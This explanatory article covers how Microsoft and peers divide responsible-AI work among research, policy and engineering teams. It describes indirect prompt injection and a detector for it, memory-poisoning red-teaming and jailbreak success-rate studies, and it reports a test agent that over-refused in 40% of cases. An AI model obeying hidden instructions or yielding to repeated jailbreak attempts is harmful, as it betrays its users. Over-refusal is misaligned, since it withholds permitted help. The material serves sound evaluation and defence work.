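# How AI developers divide responsible-AI work between research, policy and engineering teams

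## What are the three functions, and where did the division come from?

Responsible AI is the usual name for a company's work to find and reduce the harms its AI systems may cause, which range from unfair treatment of a job applicant to catastrophic misuse. Frontier developers, the companies that train or deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually divide this work among three functions. Research teams study the harms, policy teams write the company's internal rules and judge cases under them, and engineering teams build the tests and safeguards. Microsoft has described its version of the split more openly than its competitors have, in yearly reports since 2024 and in posts before that, so the division's origins are easiest to trace there. However, almost all of this record comes from Microsoft or its employees and reflects their perspective.

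Job titles are a poor guide to who does what. It helps more to look at what each function hands to the others.

The research function produces findings and measures. A finding might be that a model tends to stereotype people in a particular way, and a measure might be a method for counting how often it does so before and after attempts to fix it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes one example, a test in which one language model simulates a user talking to a product and another grades the product's answers against a scheme that experts wrote.

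The policy function sets rules that bind every team in the company and decides individual cases. Microsoft's main set of rules is the Responsible AI Standard, which governs how the company develops and deploys AI. As an example of an individual case, Microsoft (2021) describes a California police department that wanted to run real-time facial recognition on body-worn cameras and dashcams. The company judged the use premature and turned down the deal.

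Engineering teams produce tools and feasibility reports. The tools include content filters, monitoring systems and software such as Fairlearn, which helps data scientists check whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. In a feasibility report, engineers assess whether a product team could comply with a draft rule using existing methods. Without this feedback, a policy office could easily require a test that nobody knows how to run. Microsoft lists providing it among its engineering teams' duties.

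These are functions, not departments, and people often move between them. Microsoft counts researchers who sit inside engineering teams as part of its research function. Sarah Bird has worked in all three functions, according to Microsoft's profile of her. She was a founding member of a Microsoft research group called FATE, contributed to the Responsible AI Standard, and now leads the team that builds tests and mitigations for AI products.

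Companies have reason to divide the work because designing a valid measure of stereotyping, drafting a rule that hundreds of teams can follow, and shipping a filter that runs on every request take different skills. The work also moves at different speeds, since a study can take months while a product team wants an answer this week. A company also has reason to separate reviewers from builders, because builders want to launch. For generative applications it rates as high-risk, Microsoft has experts from outside the product team do the red teaming, in which they deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm.

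### Two meanings of "policy"

At a technology company, "policy team" can mean the people who tell engineers what they can build (internal policy) or the people who talk to governments, which includes lobbying (public policy). Outsiders often confuse the two jobs, which require different contacts and instincts.

Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, a fact sheet from 2020, separates the two within a single office. It lists four jobs for the Office of Responsible AI (ORA), the office that writes the company's AI rules:

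- internal policy, meaning company-wide rules and a definition of who is responsible for what
- enablement, meaning getting staff, customers and partners ready to follow responsible-AI practices
- case management, meaning the review of sensitive uses, those that could seriously affect people's life chances, safety or human rights
- public policy, meaning help in shaping new laws, norms and standards

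The policy function covers internal policy and case management, along with enablement, the teaching that goes with them. Public policy is a separate kind of work, although Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI (ORA) does both. A more recent Microsoft description of ORA still lists internal practice and public policy together. Natasha Crampton, who heads the office, said in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI* that part of the job is to track AI regulation and help the company develop its positions.

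Having one office handle both public policy and internal rules is practical because adapting to a new law requires knowledge of both. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how, after the European Union passed its AI Act, working groups of governance, engineering, legal and public-policy staff checked whether company standards had to change to match the final text. The drawback is that an office that urges legislators to adopt a certain kind of rule has some reason to write similar rules for the company. An outsider who reads one of those internal rules cannot tell whether it came from a study of the risk or from a negotiating position. This concern is based on how the office is set up, not on a documented failure.

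### From one committee to three groups

Microsoft did not begin with three functions. It began with a committee that did a bit of everything.

Accounts of what prompted it differ in emphasis, but both of the following can be true. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), which summarises a case study written with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, begins with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users attacked Tay until it answered with offensive remarks, and the company apologised publicly and set about building ethics into its AI work. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, Dean Carignan, an early member of the committee, credits Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, with anticipating in 2016 that AI would be a major development and setting up a small group to examine its risks.

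The group was Aether, whose name stands for AI, ethics and effects in engineering and research. Microsoft's own sources give different dates for its founding. According to the *Aether Committee* page on Eric Horvitz's website, Horvitz and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016. The 2020 fact sheet gives the same year. Crampton, the timeline in the 2024 report and a Microsoft page on the company's wider approach to AI all give 2017.

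The dates probably differ because Horvitz and Smith set up Aether in 2016, but it wasn't made public and didn't start regular work until 2017. No Microsoft source says this explicitly. AI Business (2017) reported on 12 July 2017 that Microsoft had announced the formation of Aether, and Horvitz (2017), in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*, called the announcement recent. The page on Horvitz's website gives 2016 as the founding date but, a few paragraphs later, treats 2017 as the committee's first year.

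Its brief in 2017 was to advise chief executive Satya Nadella and the senior leadership, with members from every division. In practice it soon held all three functions:

- Its working groups studied subjects such as bias, reliability and the explanation of AI decisions.
- One working group proposed the criteria for a sensitive use in 2017, and Aether then ran the reviews. As Horvitz's website describes the process, hard cases went from that group to the full committee, which took open questions to senior leadership with a set of options and their trade-offs.
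- According to the Microsoft fact sheet, the working groups also fielded software, including Fairlearn and a tool for explaining models called InterpretML.

Aether also helped draft the six AI principles that Microsoft adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These principles are too general for an engineer to act on directly. Crampton recalls that after 2019 her office spent a lot of time working out what a word like "accountability" means in practice.

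According to Pahuja's *Lessons from Microsoft's Responsible AI Journey*, the company relied at first on volunteers and formalised the roles in 2019. That year the Aether committee helped create the Office of Responsible AI (ORA), which has its own staff and is now led by Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel. ORA took over sensitive-use reviews from Aether, wrote the Responsible AI Standard with Aether's experts, and became responsible for enforcing it and for the company's external policy work. Aether kept its advisory role and now concentrates on questions too new to have rules.

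This was the real split because it separated the people who investigate a problem from the people who decide what the company will do about it. ORA's position is a little odd, since it is one of the three functions and also coordinates all three. The organisation chart in the 2024 report places ORA above a row listing research, policy and engineering, but the text on the previous page names ORA as the home of policy.

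The engineering group came last, but its founding date is unclear. The 2020 fact sheet lists only Aether and ORA. In January 2021, Microsoft described a "hub" made up of Aether, ORA and Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering (RAISE), which was meant to give the company's engineering groups the systems and tools they needed to carry out responsible-AI processes. That post gives no founding date for RAISE, which may have formed after the fact sheet or existed earlier and only later become important enough to mention.

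The reasons for it are clearer. Ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams had piloted the first edition of the Standard, and some of them found it too open-ended. They asked for concrete requirements, templates and tools that fitted the way they already worked. Microsoft had also learned from complying with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, that a new obligation spreads through a large company only when somebody builds it into the software engineers already use. By 2025 the company was describing a "Responsible AI engineering team" with much the same job, which appears to be RAISE or its successor under another name.

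Microsoft modelled the hub-and-spoke structure on its programmes for privacy, security and accessibility. The central groups are the hub, and the spokes are employees called Responsible AI Champions, who work in product and sales teams, spot problems and explain the rules to colleagues.

### The three functions as a cycle

Carignan, who now works in Microsoft's Office of the Chief Scientist, describes the three functions as a flywheel. Researchers and red teams find a new kind of harm, policy staff revise a rule to cover it, and engineers build a tool to reduce it. Then a new model, or a new use of the old one, reveals the next risk. Carignan thinks ordinary risk management cannot keep up because AI brings new categories of risk every two or three months, and proposes treating policy like software code, with a change log and constant small revisions.

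That version comes from the interview with Pahuja, which the compliance-software company OneTrust sponsored, so it needs support from elsewhere. In the McKinsey interview about *The Insider's Guide to Innovation at Microsoft*, a book written with JoAnn Garbin, Carignan describes the same steps: evaluate the new technology, look at the harms, reflect them in policy, track compliance, and build systems that measure and reduce the risk. This provides some support, but both accounts come from Carignan, and the McKinsey interview was a sympathetic setting.

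The "policy-to-implementation pipeline" in Microsoft's 2025 report is better corroboration, though it differs from the flywheel in two ways. First, ORA starts the process by choosing which new rules to write, and research is only one influence on that choice. Red-team results, incidents and pre-release reviews feed into it, but so do new laws and the company's product plans. Second, the engineering team starts building the tools and technical instructions for a rule while ORA is still consulting researchers, engineers and lawyers on the draft. This is sensible, because the pilot teams complained about getting rules without tools, but it means engineers begin building before the text is final.

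Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the pieces of one turn of the cycle. Some AI products now remember details about a user from one conversation to the next, and Microsoft's red team has studied how an attacker can plant false memories in such a system. A programme that ORA started in 2025 examines memory among other capabilities that formal rules may not yet cover. A new policy on sensitive interactions applies to conversations that carry memory across sessions, and the company's security requirements for engineers now include safeguards for memory. Microsoft does not present these steps as a sequence and gives too few dates to show which led to which.

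Carignan's account is least convincing on speed. He told McKinsey that Microsoft can go round the whole loop "almost on a weekly basis". That may be true of testing a new model and adjusting a filter, but the Standard changes more slowly. It appeared in 2019 and had its second version in 2022. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and targeted guidance in 2024 and 2025, but fully rebuilt the Standard only in the year or so before the 2026 report. The rebuild is partly an attempt to speed up revisions by letting staff update requirements for particular scenarios, such as agents that act on a user's behalf, separately from the core requirements.

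### How many people do this work

In May 2023, Crampton wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of another job. Crampton also confirmed that Microsoft had closed what remained of a separate Ethics & Society team, which affected seven people, and argued that no single team or discipline could do the job.

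The Microsoft report published the following spring put the total at more than 400 by the end of 2023, with more than half working on responsible AI full time. The total had risen by about 60 people, while the full-time group had grown by at least 70, from 129 to more than 200. Unless Microsoft changed its way of counting, some of the new full-time staff must have been part-timers whose jobs changed, which was one of the steps Crampton had said the company would take. Pahuja's article gives lower figures, over 350 people with more than 100 full time. These match the May 2023 count and are probably repeated from it, rather than evidence of a later decline.

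Neither total shows how many people work in each function. Both include staff in sales and other roles, and the 2024 figure seems to include the more than 140 Champions. If so, about a third of the 400 had a responsible-AI role within product and sales teams and were not members of a central research, policy or engineering group. The counts are also about three years old, and the work has changed since then. Of the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases that Microsoft assessed in the year to June 2026, 30% involved agents.

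## What do the research groups study, and how do their findings reach products?

Research teams at frontier developers mainly study fairness, safety and societal impact, which covers how people use AI and how it affects them. Microsoft has current projects in all three areas.

In fairness research, work with communities in East Africa and South Asia helped lead to PazaBench, a speech-recognition leaderboard that initially covers 39 African languages. If a voice assistant recognizes English well but Yoruba badly, Yoruba speakers get a worse product, and the company can't fix the gap until someone measures it.

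Microsoft helped develop TaskTracker, a safety tool that detects indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system will read while working for a user. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the outside text, looking for signs that the model has picked up a new task. Other researchers can also use a public dataset of over 200,000 attack prompts.

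The societal-impact example is an analysis of de-identified conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Health is the most common topic on phones, and in nearly one in five health conversations, people are assessing their own symptoms. Such data can show what people ask, but not whether they trusted the answer and didn't see a doctor. Microsoft Research is separately studying which design choices encourage people to rely on AI neither too much nor too little.

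Machine-learning researchers do much of this work, but linguists and philosophers also contribute. Hanna Wallach founded Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC) in 2022, and Microsoft Research's *STAC* describes it as a team of researchers, applied scientists and linguists. Microsoft's staff profile *Hannah Washington* describes an applied scientist with a doctorate in theoretical linguistics and an interest in the norms of conversation. In Microsoft's *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, Wallach says the team's job is to measure "fuzzy human concepts" such as fairness or psychological safety. Google DeepMind employs philosophers, whose work reaches products by a different route.

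### From "demeaning" to a number

People disagree about what counts as demeaning, and nobody can directly observe how demeaning a chatbot's answer is. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out that social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring concepts with the same problem, such as democracy and ideology. The paper adapts a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, and uses text that demeans social groups as its running example.

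The evaluator begins with the background concept, which is everything anyone might reasonably mean by "demeaning". Systematisation narrows this to an explicit account of what to count. The evaluator picks the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then a definition. One existing definition covers text that has dehumanising or offensive associations, or that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This still leaves a lot of room for argument over whether a particular sentence counts, so the evaluator turns to linguistics and social psychology for patterns that a reader can spot in the text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease.

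*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) works out this step in detail. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed, separates the words of an utterance from what the speaker is doing with them and from what happens as a result. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, but the speaker is making a request, and the result may be that somebody passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat demeaning people as something a system does with words, and the harm as a result. This distinction is useful for measurement because an evaluator can see what a chatbot wrote but usually can't see how it affected the reader.

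They define an utterance as demeaning if it disempowers a group by presenting its members as different from other people. Stereotyping does this too, but it also presents the differing trait as a mark of authentic membership. For example, saying that bisexual people are "messed up" is demeaning, while saying that gay men aren't very masculine is stereotyping because it implies that a masculine gay man is less authentically gay. These examples are clear, but I expect annotators would struggle to apply the distinction to ordinary chatbot output.

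Each pattern then gets an indicator, which is a count of how often it appears. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the counts for each pattern in one output, the demeaning score for that output is:

D = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ

The score for a whole test set is the sum of its outputs' scores. This counts a comparison to vermin the same as a backhanded compliment, so an evaluator who thinks one is much worse would need to weight them differently.

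The next step is operationalisation, in which the evaluator builds the measuring instrument, such as a classifier or a set of guidelines for human annotators. If people will do the annotation, someone has to decide whether to hire sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned or crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training. The evaluator writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, runs pilots, and then applies the instrument to a sample of outputs.

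The last step is to check whether the numbers mean what they are supposed to mean. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of validity, which look like this for the demeaning-text measure:

| Kind of validity | What an evaluator could check |
|---|---|
| Face | Whether the definition looks reasonable to a colleague, who may notice that it leaves out slurs |
| Content | Whether members of the groups think it covers the right patterns, such as calling disabled people "inspirational" |
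| Convergent | Whether a classifier trained to find the same patterns gives similar scores |
| Discriminant | Whether the scores differ from scores for text that is only hostile or negative |
| Hypothesis | Whether the scores fit the known tendency of demeaning text to draw user complaints |
| Predictive | Whether the scores predict which prompts mentioned the groups |
| Consequential | Whether a filter using the scores would block people who want help writing about their own lives |

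Separating the definition from the instrument mainly helps by letting more people argue about the definition. A disability organisation can object to a list of patterns without reading any code. Wallach and colleagues contrast this approach with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. Crowdworkers for both tests received a high-level definition and had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

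Wallach and colleagues respond to the objection about cost by saying that a team can use the framework without consulting social scientists, although it would be wise to consult them when the stakes are high. They concede that better measurements won't necessarily lead companies to build better systems.

### Problems with attack rates and AI judges

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack got the system to comply with. Developers and academics use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines published studies of jailbreaking, or tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse, and finds that many of the comparisons are unsound.

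One study reported that the attack method Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model, against 31% for an older method, GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one for judging. GCG refined its attack over 500 steps, then drew only one response. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

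Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether repeating a request was enough to make a model comply. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks and gave each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with no jailbreak and at a setting that makes answers more random. The model complied at least once on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so they are only roughly comparable, but the result suggests that repetition alone can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak.

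Also, some of the requests classed as harmful were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in a category on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with seven would be borderline and complying with two would be fine. A model that answers harmless requests like these gets a worse safety score.

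The judge can distort the results too. On average, the reported success rate is:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successful attacks the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks it counts as successes. Suppose two systems each comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, the measured success rate is 60%. If it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks much safer, although both comply equally often.

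None of these problems depends on Llama 2 being an old model. They don't affect red teaming that aims only to find examples of failure, rather than to estimate how often failures occur.

Many of the judges that rate language models' outputs are now language models too. To check a judge, evaluators usually have several people rate each item, treat the most common answer as correct, and measure how often the judge agrees. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, object that some items have more than one reasonable answer. A rater who thinks a comment could be toxic or not, depending on context, still has to pick yes or no, and people and models may lean in different directions when they pick. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

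They tried five commercial models as judges on Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings. The dataset contains only forced choices, so they had to assume how often a rater who hadn't chosen "toxic" would have accepted it as a reasonable answer. When they assumed 30%, the usual check selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose decisions to allow or block a comment matched people's 55% of the time, while Mistral Small's matched 84% of the time. When they assumed 20% or less, the usual check selected the best judge.

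The 34% figure therefore depends heavily on a guess. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, is more convincing because it covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It still finds that the usual check can select a judge that is up to 31% worse, though the typical gap is smaller. Adding a "maybe" option for items where both answers are reasonable partly fixes the problem. In the earlier version's simulations, one rating per item with this option worked as well as three without it.

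### How the research became ASSERT

Product teams often can't use what researchers publish. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who evaluate language-model systems for harms such as stereotyping and demeaning text. No more than one or two of them used any given published measure. All 12 had rejected public tests that didn't fit their product, and many had built their own. One, for instance, needed tests for situations at work, but most public tests were designed for general chat. Half worried that a model might have trained on the answers to public benchmarks. Because the sample was small and few people responded to the invitation, the interviews don't show how common these obstacles are.

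Microsoft had turned research into software before with Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit that Amershi, Kamar and colleagues trace to two papers on building numerical fairness measures into prediction systems. That step was fairly direct because the papers already contained the mathematics. A definition of "demeaning" is harder to turn into software, and every product needs a slightly different one.

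Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether a language model could draft them. Its output is a "concept spec", a set of patterns that each have four parts:

- a template with slots, such as "text that refers to [target group] and conveys [hate expression] toward it"
- definitions of the key terms
- the values each slot can take, such as religion or disability for the group, and slur or dehumanisation for the expression
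- the theories that justify including the pattern

The pattern-based approach comes from Corvi and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues compared a single prompt to OpenAI's o3 model with a system in which AI agents review the literature, simulate a panel of experts, and then draft and criticise the spec. They also converted published human work on each concept into the same format.

The results were mixed. For hate-based rhetoric, an expert gave all three versions 1 out of 5 for clarity. Both AI versions scored 3 for granularity, meaning how finely they draw distinctions, and the human version scored 1. For digital empathy, the single prompt scored 4 for clarity and the elaborate system scored 1. On provenance, which covers whether sources are real and decisions traceable, the elaborate system scored 2 and the human version scored 5. Only one expert assessed each concept, and both experts were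 co-authors, so these scores are closer to two informed opinions than to a trial. They suggest that an AI draft needs careful human editing.

Microsoft (2026) announced the resulting tool, ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing), on 2 June 2026. The open-source software turns a written description of how an AI system should behave into tests. Its path from research is unusually easy to trace because Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* cites Agarwal and colleagues for the tool's first step and includes Wallach, Chouldechova, Sheng and Washington in its credits.

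Microsoft's worked example is a travel-planning agent. The developer specifies that the agent shouldn't invent flight prices, exceed the user's budget or make stereotyped assumptions about a traveller because of age or disability. ASSERT expands this into a concept spec, then a list of acceptable and unacceptable behaviours, which a policy expert can edit. It generates test conversations, runs the agent through them and records each tool the agent uses. An AI judge scores every run and cites the rule and the action behind its verdict. In the example results, the agent refused too much in 40% of cases and violated policy in 60%, a distinction that a single average would not show.

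Microsoft compared ASSERT with an in-house method that generated tests more directly from the same written requirements. Across five behaviours and three target models, ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and turned up about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. It also produced about half as many tests that were useless for comparison because every model behaved the same way. The AI judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80–90% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other about 90% of the time.

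I find the coverage results more persuasive than the agreement figures, because STAC's own researchers have explained why agreement can mislead. Microsoft gives one range for more than ten concepts, without the breakdown by target system that Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Microsoft does warn that vague descriptions still produce vague tests and that a good result doesn't certify compliance.

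Microsoft also uses a related framework internally. The company describes a central process that turns definitions of risks into automated tests, with policy and domain experts checking the work, and says it builds on STAC's research. So the findings have reached Microsoft's testing, but this does not show that Copilot demeans people less often than it otherwise would.

### Ethics advice at Google DeepMind

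Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, has worked at Google DeepMind since 2017. According to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which summarises a Guardian profile, he was for a time the only philosopher at a frontier AI lab, and his job was to anticipate the ethical consequences of what the engineers were building.

Gabriel now has colleagues working on related questions. Shevlin joined DeepMind this year to work on machine minds and relationships between humans and AI (Shevlin 2026). Keeling, a philosopher at Google, wrote a *Nature* paper with Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and James Evans on the ethics that AI agents will require. Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling earlier led *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length study of questions such as when an assistant manipulates its user and how human it should seem.

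This kind of work reaches products mainly through advice, which is harder to trace than software. The best-documented case I know of is Sparrow, a research chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022 in a paper Gabriel co-wrote. DeepMind trained Sparrow to follow 23 rules, including one against pretending to have a human identity, and drew on earlier research into the harms of language models when writing them. Ethical analysis shaped how the model behaved, but Sparrow was a prototype that DeepMind never released to the public.

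The evidence that research influenced Gemini, Google's main AI model, is much weaker. Google's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025) appeared in a newsletter for its Workspace customers while Google was adding agents to its products. This shows that the product side knew about the research and was happy to publicise it, but not that anybody changed Gemini because of it. I know of no specific change that outsiders can confidently trace to Gabriel's group.

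The group may still have had influence. If an ethicist talks a product team out of a bad idea early on, outsiders will probably never hear about it. But Google benefits from having respected philosophers on staff whether or not it takes their advice, so it is reasonable to ask for an example of their influence.

### When the findings embarrass the employer

STAC's published criticism is mostly about other people's work. Chouldechova and colleagues criticized jailbreaking studies from outside Microsoft, and the model they tested was Meta's. Their paper is valuable, but it reveals little about how Microsoft would handle a finding that made the company look bad.

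The best-known test of this happened at Google in 2020, when Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led its Ethical AI team. They wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others, which argued that ever-larger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed biases from web text and could mislead people with fluent writing. Google was investing heavily in such models. Its managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

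Gebru asked who had objected and why, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google wouldn't meet her conditions. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru said she had been fired.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He wrote that Google required two weeks for internal review but had received the paper a day before its deadline, and that the paper ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google often approved papers on much shorter notice. Chief executive Sundar Pichai later apologised to staff for the doubts the episode had raised and promised a review of what had happened.

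Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. The press reported that she had been using automated scripts to search for messages about Gebru's treatment, which does not contradict Google's account.

Dean's criticism of the paper may have had some merit, since reviewers often ask authors to cite more research. But Google chose the reviewers, employed the authors and had a commercial interest in the conclusion, so outsiders had little reason to trust the review even if it was fair.

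Competition seems to be a major reason for more recent restrictions on publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and added more layers of approval. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that it had become harder to publish work that helped competitors or made Gemini look bad by comparison. Delaying a paper on a new training method is ordinary commercial secrecy, but withholding unflattering comparisons is more worrying because customers and regulators need them.

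WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. One economist who left had complained internally that the team was starting to advocate for the company. OpenAI disputed this and said it had expanded its economic research. These accounts rely largely on unnamed insiders, and it is hard to know what a company has chosen not to publish.

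Less public information is available for 2026. Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy in the year to June 2026 to address concerns about AI. This may help employees raise problems internally, but it does not give them a right to publish.

Outside co-authors offer some protection. Google could tell its own staff to take their names off *Stochastic Parrots*, but it could not tell Bender, who worked at the University of Washington, to do the same, and the paper came out in March 2021. Several of the STAC papers also have university authors. However, the practitioner interviews and the AI-judge study had lead authors who did at least part of the work as Microsoft interns, and an intern who hopes for a job is in a weaker position than a tenured professor.

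## How does a policy office set rules and review sensitive uses?

At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI (ORA) sets requirements for product teams through the Responsible AI Standard and reviews of individual cases. A research finding alone doesn't oblige a product team to act. Rules have to work for hundreds of products at once, but in a review ORA can consider a single product, who will use it and what could happen to them.

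### From a principle to a pass mark

The one-sentence fairness principle in Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, that AI systems should treat all people fairly, is too general to test a product against.

The teams that piloted the 2019 first edition of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard still had much the same problem. Laws and norms had not caught up with the risks of AI, so Microsoft drew on its research, policy and engineering staff to write more concrete guidance for the 2022 edition. That edition, which is public, divides the company's six AI principles into 17 goals and each goal into requirements.

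Three of the goals concern fairness. One covers stereotyping and demeaning output, and another covers how systems allocate things like loans and jobs. The third is quality of service, which means that a system should work about equally well for different groups of people. Under this goal, a team has to:

1. identify the groups at risk of worse service, including groups that combine characteristics, such as older women
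2. check whether its data cover those groups, and fill the gaps
3. choose its measures and write down a minimum level of performance for each group and a maximum acceptable difference between groups
4. run the evaluation, and rework the system if it misses the targets
5. document any justifiable reason for a remaining difference, and tell customers about it

Speech recognition shows how this works. The usual measure is the word error rate:

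WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words that the system substitutes, leaves out and wrongly inserts, and N is the number of words the person said. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five companies' systems on interviews with Black and white Americans. Even the best system, Microsoft's, had an error rate of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers.

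If the team had set a maximum error rate of 20% for every group and a maximum gap of five percentage points, the system would exceed both limits. A reviewer could establish this without a view on what fairness means.

However, the team chooses the targets. If it had allowed a 30% error rate and a 15-point gap, the same system would have passed. The Standard requires the team to write its targets down, where a reviewer can question them, but it doesn't specify what they should be. It would be hard to set one target for every product, since a 12-point gap matters far more in a court transcript than in holiday video captions.

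### The 2026 rewrite

By 2025 the Standard had many attachments, including a Frontier Governance Framework for models whose capabilities could threaten national security or public safety. The 2026 rewrite puts them into one structure.

Microsoft's rules treat building AI separately from using another company's AI. The Developer Chapter covers the technology that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. The new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications when Microsoft gives them to its own staff or puts them on its websites and in its products. A team deploying an application knows less than the developer about how it was made, so it first studies the developer's documentation and checks whether the planned use is sensitive or restricted. The team then assesses likely misuses, records any remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead, and watches for problems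 after launch.

The Developer Chapter sets different requirements for models, platform services (which customers use to build their own systems) and finished applications. Each layer has core requirements, which always apply, and scenario requirements, which apply only in particular circumstances. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, meaning that the team identifies which of its capabilities or uses bring in additional requirements.

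A chatbot that holds open-ended conversations and remembers its users would have to meet both the core requirements for applications and those of the Sensitive Interactions Policy. Microsoft says this policy requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour, sets boundaries to help users avoid emotional entanglement, and adds safeguards for young people. If the chatbot could also send messages on a user's behalf, it would have to meet the requirements for agents too. A tool that only transcribes meetings would probably need to meet just the core requirements.

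Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives a real example, systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, which now face some of the company's strictest measures. Scenario requirements are easier to update than the core ones, but they can be as vague as a principle. For instance, someone has to decide whether a chatbot is behaving like a human when it tells a grieving user that it is sorry, and then someone has to measure that behavior. Researchers had the same difficulty with "demeaning".

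Microsoft reports that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the rewrite. They came from responsible-AI research, engineering and policy, as well as security and product development. ORA's staff and their colleagues compared the draft with more than 100 enacted and proposed laws, and the company held workshops with outside experts. Policy, engineering and research staff now jointly maintain the guidance that turns each requirement into instructions for engineers.

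Involving the people who will have to follow the rules is sensible, especially after the complaints about the first edition, but it also gives product teams a chance to weaken requirements that would slow them down. The number of participants doesn't show whether this happened, and Microsoft hasn't described what they disagreed about or which proposals it dropped.

### Which cases go to review

A case needs a sensitive-use review if the foreseeable use or misuse of the system could:

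- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system prioritises access to healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as when a factory relies on AI for its safety alerts
- restrict someone's human rights, as when cameras with computer vision in a public square discourage people from assembling there

The word "misuse" matters because it stops a team from avoiding review by describing only the use it hopes for.

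According to Microsoft's 2024 report, employees across the company are responsible for reporting sensitive uses. In practice, this duty falls mostly on the teams building a product or selling a customised system. Both have reasons to want a quick launch, but the process partly depends on them volunteering for extra scrutiny. Screening questions in the company's central workflow tool reduce this dependence. For example, before the EU's bans on certain uses of AI took effect, Microsoft sent engineering teams questions to identify systems that might fall under them, and experts followed up on unclear answers. Teams starting new projects still have to answer those questions.

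The reviewers belong to ORA's Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team, whose members have backgrounds in fields such as engineering, law, social science, cybersecurity and international relations. Particularly high-impact cases also go to a Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members specialize in human rights, privacy and other subjects and serve in addition to their regular jobs in research, policy and engineering. The reviewers help the product team identify risks, and then the reviewers issue requirements, which often go beyond those in the Standard.

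Smart Impression is a good example of what a policy office can require. Radiologists end their reports with an "impression", a summary of the important findings that other doctors rely on, and Smart Impression drafts it with a language model. The main danger is that the draft mentions something the radiologist never found, or leaves out where in the body a finding was. Practising radiologists helped Microsoft check each release for such errors.

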